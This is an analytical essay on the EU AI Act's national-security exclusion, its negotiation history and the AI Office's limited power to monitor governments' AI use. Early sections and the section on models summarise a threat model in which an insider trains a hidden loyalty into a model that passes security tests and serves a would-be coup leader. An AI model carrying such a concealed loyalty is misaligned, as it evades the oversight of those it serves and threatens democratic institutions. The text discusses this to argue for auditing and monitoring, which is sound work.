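# The EU AI Office and the AI Act's National-Security Exclusion: Limits on Monitoring State Use of AI

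## What a monitor of state AI use needs, and how the EU divides the work

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models. These models, which include large language models, can do many different tasks and go into many different products. The Office works under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. It can demand documents from developers, inspect their models and prepare fines against them. But the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and outsiders can rarely check what a government does in those areas.

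A monitor is a body that regularly collects and publishes evidence on who controls powerful AI and how they use it. The AI Office is a candidate to monitor governments mainly because few other public bodies have any power over the companies that build the models, though it was not designed for this role. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Outside the EU, it finds no binding duty on model developers to undergo evaluation, and almost none of the evaluation bodies it identifies have the power to act on the results. The sample leaves out the United States and China, so it suggests that the EU is unusual among other jurisdictions but cannot show that it is unique.

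### Why watch governments at all

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the main argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. Someone who wants to seize a state, or to stay in office illegally, needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and analysts to find opponents, and any of them can refuse, stall or leak. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts, the ruler no longer needs their consent.

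Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of government or a general could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would pass its security tests and then be deployed in an army or a ministry. Or a few officials and executives could keep the strongest tools for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy to themselves, while courts, parliaments and rivals had only weaker ones. They want developers to audit models for secret loyalties and share their best systems among several institutions. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Most of these remedies depend on someone outside the ruling group being able to see which AI systems it runs, which is the argument for having a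 monitor.

The argument is a forecast about what very capable AI would make possible, so past coups can illustrate it but cannot confirm it. It assumes that AI can replace people across whole armies and administrations, including for physical work, and it is unclear how soon that will be true. A monitor might also see a coup coming and be unable to stop it. But a government can entrench itself with much less capable AI, by using it to track protesters, sift critics' messages, or automate decisions that a reluctant official would once have delayed. The case for monitoring therefore does not depend on the coup scenario, and much the same information is useful either way: which systems a government runs, on whose orders, and who else has access to comparable ones.

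### Four requirements

A monitor of state AI use must be able to examine the uses that matter. If it can examine a tax office's chatbot but not the software an intelligence service runs on phone records, its reports may be accurate but leave out the more important uses.

A monitor of state AI use needs the power to compel information. Unless governments have a legal duty to answer and face a penalty for answering falsely, the monitor depends on what they choose to disclose, such as the projects they are proud of. Journalists lack this power and often depend on leaks. Compelling the developer instead of the government helps only in part. A developer knows what it sold and to whom, but may receive no information about how a ministry uses a model on its own computers.

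Independence means that those being monitored cannot appoint, dismiss or instruct the monitor, or withhold the resources it needs. This applies to AI developers as well as governments, because a hidden loyalty in an AI system would begin inside its developer. A monitor that relied on developers for staff or expertise would therefore be less independent.

A monitor also needs the freedom to publish, so that it can warn judges, opposition parties and voters about what it finds. This freedom is hard to combine with the power to compel disclosure, because laws that force people to hand over secrets usually also force the recipient to keep them. Members of a parliamentary intelligence committee, for example, may read classified files but can publish very little of what they read.

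Some of these requirements matter more than others. If a monitor has no reach over a particular use of AI, its other strengths do not help it monitor that use. Weak independence is a matter of degree, and it reduces how much readers can trust the findings but does not make them worthless.

### The EU and the limits of its powers

The EU is a union of 27 states with its own institutions. According to the European Union's *Set-up and location*, the Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt them. Voters elect the Parliament directly. The Council consists of ministers from the national governments, so the governments that a monitor would watch also help write the law it would work under. The European Council is a separate body in which the heads of state or government set political direction. The Court of Justice reviews whether the institutions act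 legally and interprets EU law when national courts ask it to.

The member states do most of the work of applying the law, and the Commission checks that they do it properly. The EU has too few staff to do this work itself. It employs around 60,000 people for a population of 450 million, while the French finance ministry alone employs around 140,000.

The EU has only the powers that its member states gave it by treaty, a rule called conferral. The European Commission's list of areas in which the EU may pass laws includes the single market, consumer protection, migration, and justice and fundamental rights, but not national security. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, in the consolidated text (European Union, 2016), national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

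The AI Act is based mainly on the EU's power to regulate the single market, as is the law that amended it in July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This helps explain why the Act regulates a ministry as the maker or user of a product, and affects the ministry's exercise of public power only through that role.

Article 7 of the treaty lets the EU respond directly to a government that dismantles democracy at home. Four fifths of the Council's members, with the Parliament's consent, may determine that there is a clear risk of a state seriously breaching the EU's values. That state's voting rights can be suspended only after the European Council unanimously finds a serious and persistent breach. A monitor's evidence could be used in such a case, but other governments would decide what to do with it.

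### Models, systems and their supervisors

The AI Act distinguishes a model, such as a language model, from the system that contains it, such as a chatbot. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for private use. A public authority can be a provider or a deployer.

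The European Parliament and Council used the Omnibus to change how supervision is divided. Market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems comply with the Act, are responsible for most supervision at the national level.

| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose AI model | AI Office |
| A system whose provider, or another firm in the same group, also made the model | AI Office, for the provider and for deployers inside the group |
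| The use of that system by anyone else, such as a ministry | National authority |
| A system that runs on an unrelated company's model | National authority |
| A system that a police force or border authority provides itself, or one for the administration of justice | National authority |
| A system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office, for the provider and for deployers inside the group |
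| A system that an EU institution or agency provides or uses | European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own bodies |

Suppose an interior ministry rents an assistant from a company that also developed the underlying model. The AI Office supervises the company for both the model and the assistant, while a national authority supervises the ministry as deployer. If the ministry's engineers instead build their own tool on a downloaded model, the ministry becomes a provider as well as a deployer, and the AI Office supervises only the company that made the model. If an intelligence service then uses such a tool purely for national security, the Act no longer applies to the system.

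This division covers some of the dangers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe better than others. A hidden loyalty is a property of the model, so the AI Office could in principle test for it. Exclusive access depends on what a developer supplies and to whom, and the Office can at least question the developer about that. Loyalty to a single office-holder may come only from the instructions and access rights that a deployer sets up after purchase. A national authority would have to find that, and it belongs to the same state as the ministry it is checking.

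The AI Office and national authorities work together in some cases. A national authority that suspects a provider under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to assess the matter, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. The Office may also sometimes need to examine a public authority's data or AI system during an investigation, and Article 75(1c) then requires the national market surveillance authority to assist.

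### The AI Act from August 2024 to December 2026

The Act applies in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the main dates. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) and the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) give the Omnibus dates.

- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
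- 2 February 2025: the definitions and the first bans on particular AI practices start to apply.
- 2 August 2025: duties begin for providers of general-purpose AI models. Member states are due to have named their national authorities.
- November 2025: the Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus.
- 27 July 2026: the Omnibus takes effect, three days after its publication.
- 2 August 2026: enforcement starts, at EU level for models and at both levels for the bans and the transparency rules.
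- 2 December 2026: new bans apply to AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

This list omits the rules that bear most directly on the state as a user of AI because they do not apply yet. These are the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which cover areas including policing, border control and the courts. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. Systems meant for public authorities that are already in use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly, although the bans already apply to them. One reason the European Parliament and Council gave for the postponement was delays in setting up the national authorities, which the EU relies on to watch ministries and police forces.

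### The evidence and its weak points

The evidence on how far the AI Office could monitor governments' use of AI includes more written law than observed practice. Legal texts come first because they define what the Office may do. They cannot show whether it does so, or how officials will interpret a word like "exclusively" when a police database also serves the security service.

Court rulings and negotiation records help interpret that word. But the rulings mostly concern older disputes over communications data, so they apply to AI only by analogy, and negotiation records show what each side wanted more reliably than what the final text means. Documents on the Office's place in the Commission, its staff and its budget are relevant to its independence. They can establish that somebody has the means to pressure the Office, but actual pressure is less likely to be documented.

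The enforcement record shows that the Office is active, but its formal powers over models date only from August 2026 and apply to companies. Developers' disclosures might name government customers or describe what those customers may do with a model, but the companies write these documents themselves and have commercial reasons to leave customers out.

Official registers and reports on police and border AI give more direct evidence of actual use, but the authorities supply the entries, and the public cannot see the most sensitive ones. Investigations and inspections give the most direct evidence because someone has examined a particular system in a particular agency. They usually begin with a leak, a complaint or a lucky document request, so they can prove that a practice exists but provide almost no evidence of how common it is.

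## What the law excludes and what it leaves in

The national-security exclusion is in Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which has three subparagraphs and fewer than 150 words. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus did not change them. Their exact wording matters because a use that falls under them is exempt from the whole Act, including its bans. One ban covers AI systems that use people's biometric data, such as images of their faces, to deduce their political opinions or religious beliefs. An intelligence service that did this purely for national security would not breach the AI Act, though it might breach other laws.

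### Article 2(3), subparagraph by subparagraph

The first subparagraph excludes areas outside the scope of EU law from the Act, which would be true anyway under the rule of conferral. It then goes further and provides that the Act must not "affect the competences of the Member States concerning national security", where a competence is a legal power to decide. This applies whatever type of body a state entrusts with the task, so the clause can cover a private contractor as well as a secret service.

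The first subparagraph does not contain the word "exclusively". A government could therefore try to rely on it where the narrower second subparagraph does not apply, by arguing that a duty under the Act hampers its security work even though the police also use the system. It is doubtful that this argument would succeed, since the Court of Justice has held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because it aims to protect national security. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cite that ruling and give an official reading of the exclusion. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators refer companies to them. For example, *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, recommends them as important guidance.

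People who refer to the exclusion usually mean the second subparagraph. It takes AI systems out of the Act "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Placing a system on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, and includes providing online access. Putting a system into service means supplying it to its deployer for first use, or starting to use one's own. The Act does not define use, but the Commission interprets it broadly as deployment at any moment after the system has been placed on the market or put into service.

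The word "exclusively" can be read in two ways. On one reading, a system qualifies only if nobody uses it for anything else, so an army would lose the exclusion by buying ordinary commercial software. On the other, each sale and each use qualifies or fails according to its own purpose. The phrase "in so far" favours the second reading, and so does Recital 24. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles that guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, a system sold for civilian or police work should fall outside the Act when someone uses it for national security, with or without modifying it.

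The third subparagraph concerns systems that never enter the EU market. The Act normally applies to a provider or deployer in another country if someone uses the system's output in the EU. This rule is meant to stop European organisations from avoiding the Act by contracting work out to foreign firms (Recital 22, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*). The third subparagraph makes an exception where the output is used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a European intelligence service sends travel records to an American contractor and receives a ranked list of suspects, the contractor has no obligations under the Act as long as the service uses the list exclusively for national security. Such an arrangement would be very hard for a monitor to detect, because the software, its documentation and the staff who run it are all outside the EU.

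Article 2(4) exempts foreign public authorities and international organisations from the Act when they use AI under a police cooperation agreement with the EU or a member state, provided that they offer adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The European police force that receives the results is still accountable for using them lawfully.

In Recital 24, the legislators gave different reasons for excluding military and national-security uses. They considered public international law the more appropriate framework for lethal force and other military AI. For national security, they cited the treaty rule that it remains each state's sole responsibility, and the particular needs and national rules of security work. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, examine this last reason using the Netherlands as an example.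 The Dutch intelligence service works under a 2017 law that requires accurate data, trustworthy algorithms and human involvement, which is close to what the AI Act requires of high-risk systems, so the exclusion may make little difference there. They are much less comfortable with the exclusion for states whose services have a questionable record, and they argue that the treaty did not require the EU to exclude national security. For monitoring, even the Dutch case is only partly reassuring, because a good national law still leaves the checking to bodies inside the state.

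### The purpose decides, not the user

The Commission's 2025 guidelines explicitly base the exclusion on a system's purpose, regardless of who runs it. If an intelligence agency hires a private operator to run live face recognition for intelligence gathering, the Act does not cover that use.

The same test can bring an intelligence service under the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May 2026, determine whether a body counts as a law enforcement authority by the tasks it performs, not its official title. When an intelligence service investigates or prosecutes crimes, the systems it uses for that work may therefore be high-risk, like those of any police force. The Act permits high-risk systems but subjects them to special duties.

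Police forces cannot avoid the Act by describing their work as security. The Act defines law enforcement to include protecting the public against threats to public security, and the Commission treats every use of AI for that purpose as covered. The Commission says the Act also covers Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, which makes sense because an EU agency has no national security of its own to invoke.

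National security is hard to separate from public security. The Court of Justice has defined national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including from terrorism. Yet the Act's ban on police use of live face recognition in public places has an exception for preventing terrorist attacks, which would be pointless if counter-terrorism always fell outside the Act. The same plot can therefore be a national security matter when an intelligence service investigates it and a law enforcement matter when the police do.

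Plixavra Vogiatzoglou notes in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that EU law defines public security and national security in very similar terms. They differ in degree, since a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while public security concerns general and permanent risks. A developer cannot know at the time of sale which of these a customer will face. Because intelligence services and police increasingly work together, it will often be hard to tell afterwards which purpose a shared tool served.

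### How a system comes back under the Act

Under Recital 24, the Act covers a system that a company markets from the start both for national security and for another purpose, such as policing, and the company must make it comply. The Commission calls this dual use. Security agencies that buy the system may still use it for their own purposes without being subject to the Act. The May 2026 draft applies the same rule to a system that police and intelligence services develop together, if they also intend it for law enforcement.

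A system that starts out purely for military or national-security use also comes under the Act as soon as someone uses it for policing, public security, or civilian or humanitarian work. Temporary use is enough, so deployment at a single demonstration would count. Whoever puts the system to the new use must make it comply. According to the 2025 guidelines, a user who believes the system already complies must verify this first.

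The duties for high-risk systems can be a heavy burden. The European Commission's list includes a risk-management process, logs, good-quality data, human oversight and an entry in an EU database. These duties fall on the provider, but the Commission explains in the draft's general principles that anyone who changes the purpose of a system on the market so that it becomes high-risk may have to take them over. A police force that adopted an army's system could become responsible for training data that it had never seen and that the army would not show it.

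Critics doubt that compliance at this late stage can work. In an interview for *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi argues that by then regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data and trained the model, or what they assumed. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that defence systems already go through procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. But those checks may establish only that a system works for soldiers, without testing whether its data represent the people a police force will scan, which is the kind of thing the AI Act covers.

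Constantino and van der Linden ask what guarantees that the new user will comply. Recital 24 offers no guarantee, since it does not require anyone to report the change of use. The consequences for a system that comes back under the Act are also limited for now, because it is subject mainly to the bans and the transparency rules until the postponed high-risk duties start.

Vogiatzoglou suspects that the exclusion may matter less in practice than on paper. Developers who supply both security agencies and police forces would need at least two versions of a system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not, and a version for national security alone might not be profitable. The claim that they would need two versions seems too strong, because an intelligence service is free to buy the compliant one. Whether a national-security version would be profitable depends on demand, and European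 defence spending is rising. Besliu, for example, describes an €18 million project in which the EU's defence fund pays for military AI. Even if Vogiatzoglou is right and most suppliers comply, a monitor would get documents about the product but learn nothing about what the intelligence service does with it.

### One face-recognition product, three buyers and a loan

Suppose a company sells software that identifies people in a crowd by comparing camera images with a database of faces, and an intelligence service, a police force and a border agency each buy it.

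The company offers the product for both policing and intelligence work, which makes it dual-use. The European Commission gives almost exactly this example in its 2025 guidelines. As the provider, the company must make the product comply. Writing "for national security only" into the contracts would probably not help if the brochure shows police officers. In its 2026 draft, the Commission determines a system's intended purpose from all of the provider's material, including manuals and advertising, and does not accept a disclaimer that the rest of the material contradicts. That passage concerns companies that disclaim high-risk uses in general, but the same reasoning applies here.

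The intelligence service can run the software live on a city square's cameras to gather intelligence, and the AI Act imposes no duties on it. The police would face the Act's ban on live recognition in public places. They may use the software there only to search for specific victims or missing persons, prevent specific threats such as a terrorist attack, or find suspects of certain crimes. They also need a national law that allows it and prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, and they must notify the responsible authorities of each use.

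The Act also covers the border agency. The ban does not apply at a border crossing point, because the Commission does not regard it as a publicly accessible space. The system is still likely to be high-risk there. The ban normally does apply in the street leading up to the crossing.

If the intelligence service lends its copy to the police for a week to look for a robbery suspect, the Act applies from the first search, and the police must ensure compliance. Because the company also sells this product to police forces, they may have little to do beyond checking that the company has met its obligations and following their own rules. Compliance would be much harder if the intelligence service had ordered a version only for itself, because nobody would have assessed that version under the Act and the police would have to start from the beginning.

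The police might also get a result without using the software themselves, by sending a photograph to the intelligence service, which runs the search and returns a name. By the reasoning of the 2026 draft, the Act applies to an intelligence service when it performs police functions, and a search for a robbery suspect looks like police work. But the service might instead have already run the search for its own intelligence purposes and later passed the name to the police. It would then arguably have used the system only for national security, and neither the exclusion nor its recital seems to cover the later sharing of a result.

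| Use of the product | Does the AI Act apply to this use? | Who must ensure compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service gathers intelligence | No | Nobody for the use; the company for the product |
| Police look for a suspect with their own copy | Yes | The company as provider, the police as deployer |
| Border agency checks travellers | Yes | The company as provider, the agency as deployer |
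| Police look for a suspect with the borrowed copy | Yes, from the first search | The police, unless the product already complies |
| Intelligence service runs a search for a police investigation | Probably | The intelligence service, as deployer |
| Intelligence service passes on the result of an earlier intelligence search | Probably not | Nobody under the AI Act |

In all these cases, the AI Office would supervise the company at most, and only if the software ran on a general-purpose model from the same company or group.

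### Whether the exclusion covers models

The duties on general-purpose models stand in a separate part of the Act, Chapter V, and it is unclear whether the exclusion reaches them.

The easier case is a commercial model that a defence ministry also uses. The developer has placed the model on the EU market for general sale and owes the Chapter V duties whatever the ministry does with it. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a vendor's page, likewise states that the use of generative AI in classified settings is outside the Act but that Chapter V still applies to the model's provider. It gives no argument for this, though the claim is hard to dispute for a model on general sale.

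The open question concerns a general-purpose model that a company builds only for a defence customer and offers to nobody else.

The wording favours covering general-purpose models even when they are supplied only for military or security use. The second and third subparagraphs of Article 2(3) refer only to AI systems. The legislators excluded "AI systems or AI models" that serve purely scientific research in Article 2(6), and used the same pair of terms for testing before release in Article 2(8), so they evidently could have excluded models in Article 2(3) too. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) sets out, also applies regardless of how the provider places the model on the market. EU courts interpret security exceptions strictly, which makes it harder to read an unwritten one into the text. The strictest duties in Chapter V exist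 because of what the most advanced models can do, and those capabilities are the same when the only customer is an army. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

The best argument against coverage comes from the first subparagraph, which is not limited to AI systems. It protects the member states' powers over national security from the Act as a whole, whatever type of body carries out the task. If the AI Office demanded the technical file of a model that a contractor built for an intelligence service, the government could object that the demand interferes with those powers. The reasons in Recital 24 also apply equally to models and systems. It would be odd for the legislators to leave a finished targeting system to international law but have the Commission inspect the model inside it.

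Some defence models fall outside Chapter V for reasons unrelated to the national-security exclusion. A model that can only recognise tanks is not general-purpose. The chapter's duties also apply to providers who place a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A ministry that trains a model in its own laboratory for its own use does not supply it to anyone. Using a system this way would still count as putting it into service, but the Act defines that term only for systems.

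A contractor with a single government customer is harder to classify, since one paid sale still looks like commercial activity. During the negotiations, the civil-society group ECNL (2022) similarly asked whether the Act would cover systems that companies developed on their own initiative to sell only to armies. The final text settles that question by excluding systems that a company places on the market exclusively for military purposes, but it has no equivalent wording for models.

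The text alone better supports the view that the Act covers a general-purpose model sold by a company to a defence customer. But a government could cite the first subparagraph to refuse cooperation and let the Court of Justice decide. The most likely dispute is probably over a developer that retrains a commercial model for a defence or interior ministry. The AI Office could question the developer about the original model, but it would again be unclear whether the Act covers the ministry's version. A developer could put a hidden loyalty of the kind Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe into the ministry's version alone, and the AI Office might not be able to ask about it.

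### Who checks that "exclusively" is true

Article 2(3) does not require an agency to apply for the exclusion, register that it is using it or explain why. Providers assess the intended purpose of their own systems, and market surveillance authorities supervise that assessment. Vogiatzoglou expects the Commission and the national authorities to oversee the exclusion until a case reaches the Court of Justice, and says their approaches may differ a good deal from country to country.

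An authority that took up this task would face a circular problem. Its power to demand documents comes from the AI Act, and the agency would claim that the Act does not apply. To check that claim, the authority would need to see the operational files that the agency was refusing to hand over.

There has also been little enforcement to learn from. About a year after the first bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that the power to enforce them was divided among many national authorities, none of which had announced any action. Besliu writes that no single EU institution has the authority to track AI systems from EU-funded defence projects after the projects end. Gambula attributes this to national sovereignty, which he thinks rules out the kind of central oversight that the US Department of Defense has over its own AI.

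Oversight may sometimes be possible under data protection law instead. Vogiatzoglou argues that data protection law still applies to a security agency's AI system when the personal data came from the police or from private companies, such as internet providers. That would give data protection authorities, but not the AI Office, a reason to ask questions.

Outsiders can test a claim about how an AI system is marketed more easily than a claim about how it is used. Manuals, advertisements and product demonstrations show who a company offers its system to. If the company claims to sell only for national security, a sales brochure for police chiefs is good evidence against it. When an intelligence service says it uses the system only for national security, there is usually no public document to compare with the claim.

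## Court rulings and negotiation records behind the exclusion

Governments that want to keep the EU out of security matters rely on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The preceding sentence in the article requires the EU to respect essential state functions, including territorial integrity, law and order, and national security. Being on that list does not exempt a subject from EU law, since the EU legislates on police work. The separate sentence on national security must therefore add something, but governments and the Court of Justice disagree about how much. Governments have read it as excluding the whole subject from EU law, while the Court has read it as leaving states with a responsibility that they must often exercise within EU law, especially when they make private companies do part of the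 work.

### What the Court decided in 2020

The Court set out its view in two judgments on 6 October 2020. Both concerned traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

In one case, whose background the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, the campaign group Privacy International challenged the British intelligence services' bulk collection of such data under a 1984 telecommunications law. A specialised British tribunal found in September 2017 that the practice had respected the right to private life from the time the government admitted to it. The tribunal also asked the Court of Justice how EU law applied. The other judgment, *La Quadrature du Net*, dealt with French and Belgian laws that made phone and internet companies retain the data of all their customers in case the authorities needed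 it. The challengers included digital-rights groups and a Belgian lawyers' association.

Several governments argued that the EU's directive on privacy and electronic communications (the ePrivacy Directive) could not apply to their laws, because the laws served national security and Article 4(2) left that to the states. The Court disagreed. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation requiring* (2020), the directive covers national laws that require communications companies to retain data or forward it to intelligence services. The directive regulates how these companies handle their customers' data, which includes storing it on a government's orders. Article 15(1) of the directive also lets states restrict its privacy rights for reasons that include national security, and this permission would be useless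 if every law with a national security purpose were already outside the directive.

European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020) concluded that Article 4(2) exempts only the activities of intelligence agencies. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's article for Verfassungsblog similarly describes what is left to the states as purely governmental practices that involve no private actor. On this reading, national law governs an agency that intercepts radio signals with its own equipment, but EU law applies when the agency orders a phone company to hand over records.

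Because EU law applied, the Court could set conditions. States may not require companies to retain everybody's data as a routine precaution, or to forward it in bulk to intelligence services. But a state facing a serious threat to national security may order general retention for a limited time, which it can extend if the threat persists. The threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, and a court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to review the order. To fight serious crime or protect public security, a state may order only narrower measures, such as retaining data from particular groups or areas.

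A government therefore gains a good deal by calling a threat a matter of national security, but the ordinary risk of unrest or serious crime does not qualify. The Court's definition covers activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, or that directly threaten its population or the state itself. It does not mention the government of the day, so a ruling party that expects to lose an election cannot honestly claim that losing would threaten the constitutional structure. The party may still make the claim, and a court would then need enough evidence to reject it.

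The judgments also bear on AI. The Court accepts automated analysis of all users' traffic and location data when the conditions for general retention are met. It allows real-time collection only for people whom the authorities have a valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorism, and only after review by a court or independent body. EU law therefore already limits when an intelligence service may make phone companies run pattern-finding software over the whole population's records, regardless of what the AI Act excludes.

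The Court of Justice of the EU returned to the ePrivacy Directive in April 2024, sitting as a full court, in another case that La Quadrature du Net had brought against the French government. *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) concerned the use of personal data against counterfeiting, so it is of little help in deciding where national security begins.

### From an exception to an exclusion

The 2020 judgments depended on the difference between an exception and an exclusion. If a law covers national security but allows exceptions for it, a court can ask whether the threat is real, whether the measure is proportionate and whether anyone reviews it. If the law excludes national security, a court applying that law can ask only whether the case really concerns national security. Governments that disliked the Court's conditions therefore had a reason to write exclusions into new laws.

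The sequence of events suggests that the drafters of the exclusion had the Court's 2020 judgments in mind. In 2021 the Council of the EU agreed its position on a new regulation to replace the ePrivacy Directive. Vogiatzoglou identifies this as the governments' first attempt to exclude national security activities whether a public or a private body carries them out. That regulation never became law, but she finds almost the same wording in the AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for national security "regardless of the type of entity" involved. The phrase removes the distinction between states and companies that the Court had relied on. This does not prove what the drafters intended, because lawyers often copy wording from one draft to the next, but it is very unlikely that the judgments played no part in their thinking.

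### How the wording changed between 2021 and 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 with an exclusion only for military purposes. The recital limited this exclusion to uses that fall exclusively under the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy. ECNL, which quotes the recital, objected that the limit was unclear because the treaty provisions on that policy do not define "military purposes". The Council later added the exclusion for national security.

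| Stage | National security in the text |
|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | No separate exclusion |
| Council's position, December 2022 | Excluded, with defence and military purposes |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | No separate exclusion |
| Council presidency's compromise ideas, October 2023 | Left to the states "in line with EU law", or more flexible wording with the case law in the recitals |
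| Council's text in the final talks, December 2023 | States keep their competences, but the "exclusively" clause covers only military and defence purposes |
| Final AI Act, 2024 | States keep their competences, and the "exclusively" clause also covers national security |

The presidency of the Council of the EU passes to a different government every six months, and that government drafts the compromises. According to the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), Slovenia drafted a first version of the opening articles, including the one on scope, and France presented the first complete text in June 2022. The Czech Republic took over in July. Bertuzzi, a journalist, obtained the Czech presidency's discussion paper and reported that the presidency asked governments for their views on four open issues, including national security. In a presidency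 draft from the same year, the Council deleted a separate paragraph on the use of AI systems because Article 2(3) now excluded use as well.

On 18 November 2022 the member states' ambassadors to the EU unanimously sent the Czech text to their ministers without changes. The text already explicitly excluded national security, defence and military purposes. The ministers also unanimously adopted it on 6 December. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the exemptions to the wishes of "a number of Member States", which suggests that some governments wanted them much more than others.

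Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, calling for a longer and stricter list of bans, including a complete ban on live face recognition in public places. By October, Parliament and the Council had failed to agree on the Act's scope. The Spanish presidency then suggested two compromises in an internal note to the ambassadors, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). One was a short clause that left defence and national security to the member states "in line with EU law". The other kept the exclusion for defence but used more flexible wording for national security and mentioned the relevant case law in the recitals. Either version would have made it easier for the Court to apply its 2020 reasoning to AI. The final Act contains neither the phrase "in line with EU law" nor the reference to the case law.

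The same note contains a plan for the AI Office to monitor governments in one narrow area. In return for fewer bans, member states might have had to report regularly, perhaps twice a year, to the Office or another EU body on their police forces' use of live face recognition. The reports would have included court decisions, the number of people on watch lists and error rates, and the Office could have published annual summaries. Negotiators agreed to less than this. In a January 2024 note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the presidency told the ambassadors that the compromise contained only "limited reporting obligations at EU level". Even the fuller plan covered only law enforcement, so intelligence services would not have had to report.

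In *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning published a text that the Council presented during the final round of talks, held from 6 to 8 December 2023. Unlike the final version, its Article 2(3) mentions national security only in the clause that preserves the member states' competences. The clause on systems used "exclusively" for a purpose covers only military and defence purposes, as does the clause on output from systems outside the EU market. The Council's press release on the deal, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), and the legal journal eucrim's *AI Act* describe the agreement in the same way.

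In the final Act, both of those clauses also include national security. The January note partly explains this. Negotiators had "fine tuned" Article 2(3) to bring it closer to other recent laws, such as the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, while the accompanying recital stayed as the Council had wanted it. That recital treats national security the same way as military and defence purposes. Officials therefore probably added the reference to national security during technical work after the political deal, though they may have agreed to it in the last hours of the talks and the press release simplified the result.

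The addition matters most for private suppliers. A clause that only preserved the states' competences would largely repeat the treaty, so the Court's reading of the treaty would apply to it. A company that sold software to an intelligence service would then probably have remained subject to the Act. The final text excludes the system itself, whoever sells it. Governments obtained more than the December documents indicate, although the word "exclusively" limits the exclusion.

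### What the leaked documents can prove

The fullest account of the governments' role is *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), from the journalists' network Investigate Europe. It draws on more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' closed meetings and on interviews with people involved in the negotiations. According to the minutes of the meeting on 18 November 2022, the French representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position.

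Minutes like these are good evidence of what a government asked for, because diplomats write them to inform colleagues of each country's position and have little reason to invent one. They also record demands that governments seldom make in public. They are weaker evidence of why a clause ended up in the law. The French representative wanted to "maintain" the exclusion, which was already in the draft that all 27 ambassadors approved the same day. Maggiore and colleagues describe France as trying to widen an exemption that covered only the military, which does not match the Council's official record of the text. Their documents show that France defended the exclusion firmly and had allies, but not that the exclusion would have disappeared without France.

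The minutes also do not show what governments planned to do with the freedom they wanted. A country may insist on an exclusion to protect a surveillance programme, or because its lawyers object on principle to EU judges reviewing intelligence work. The French government did not answer the journalists' questions.

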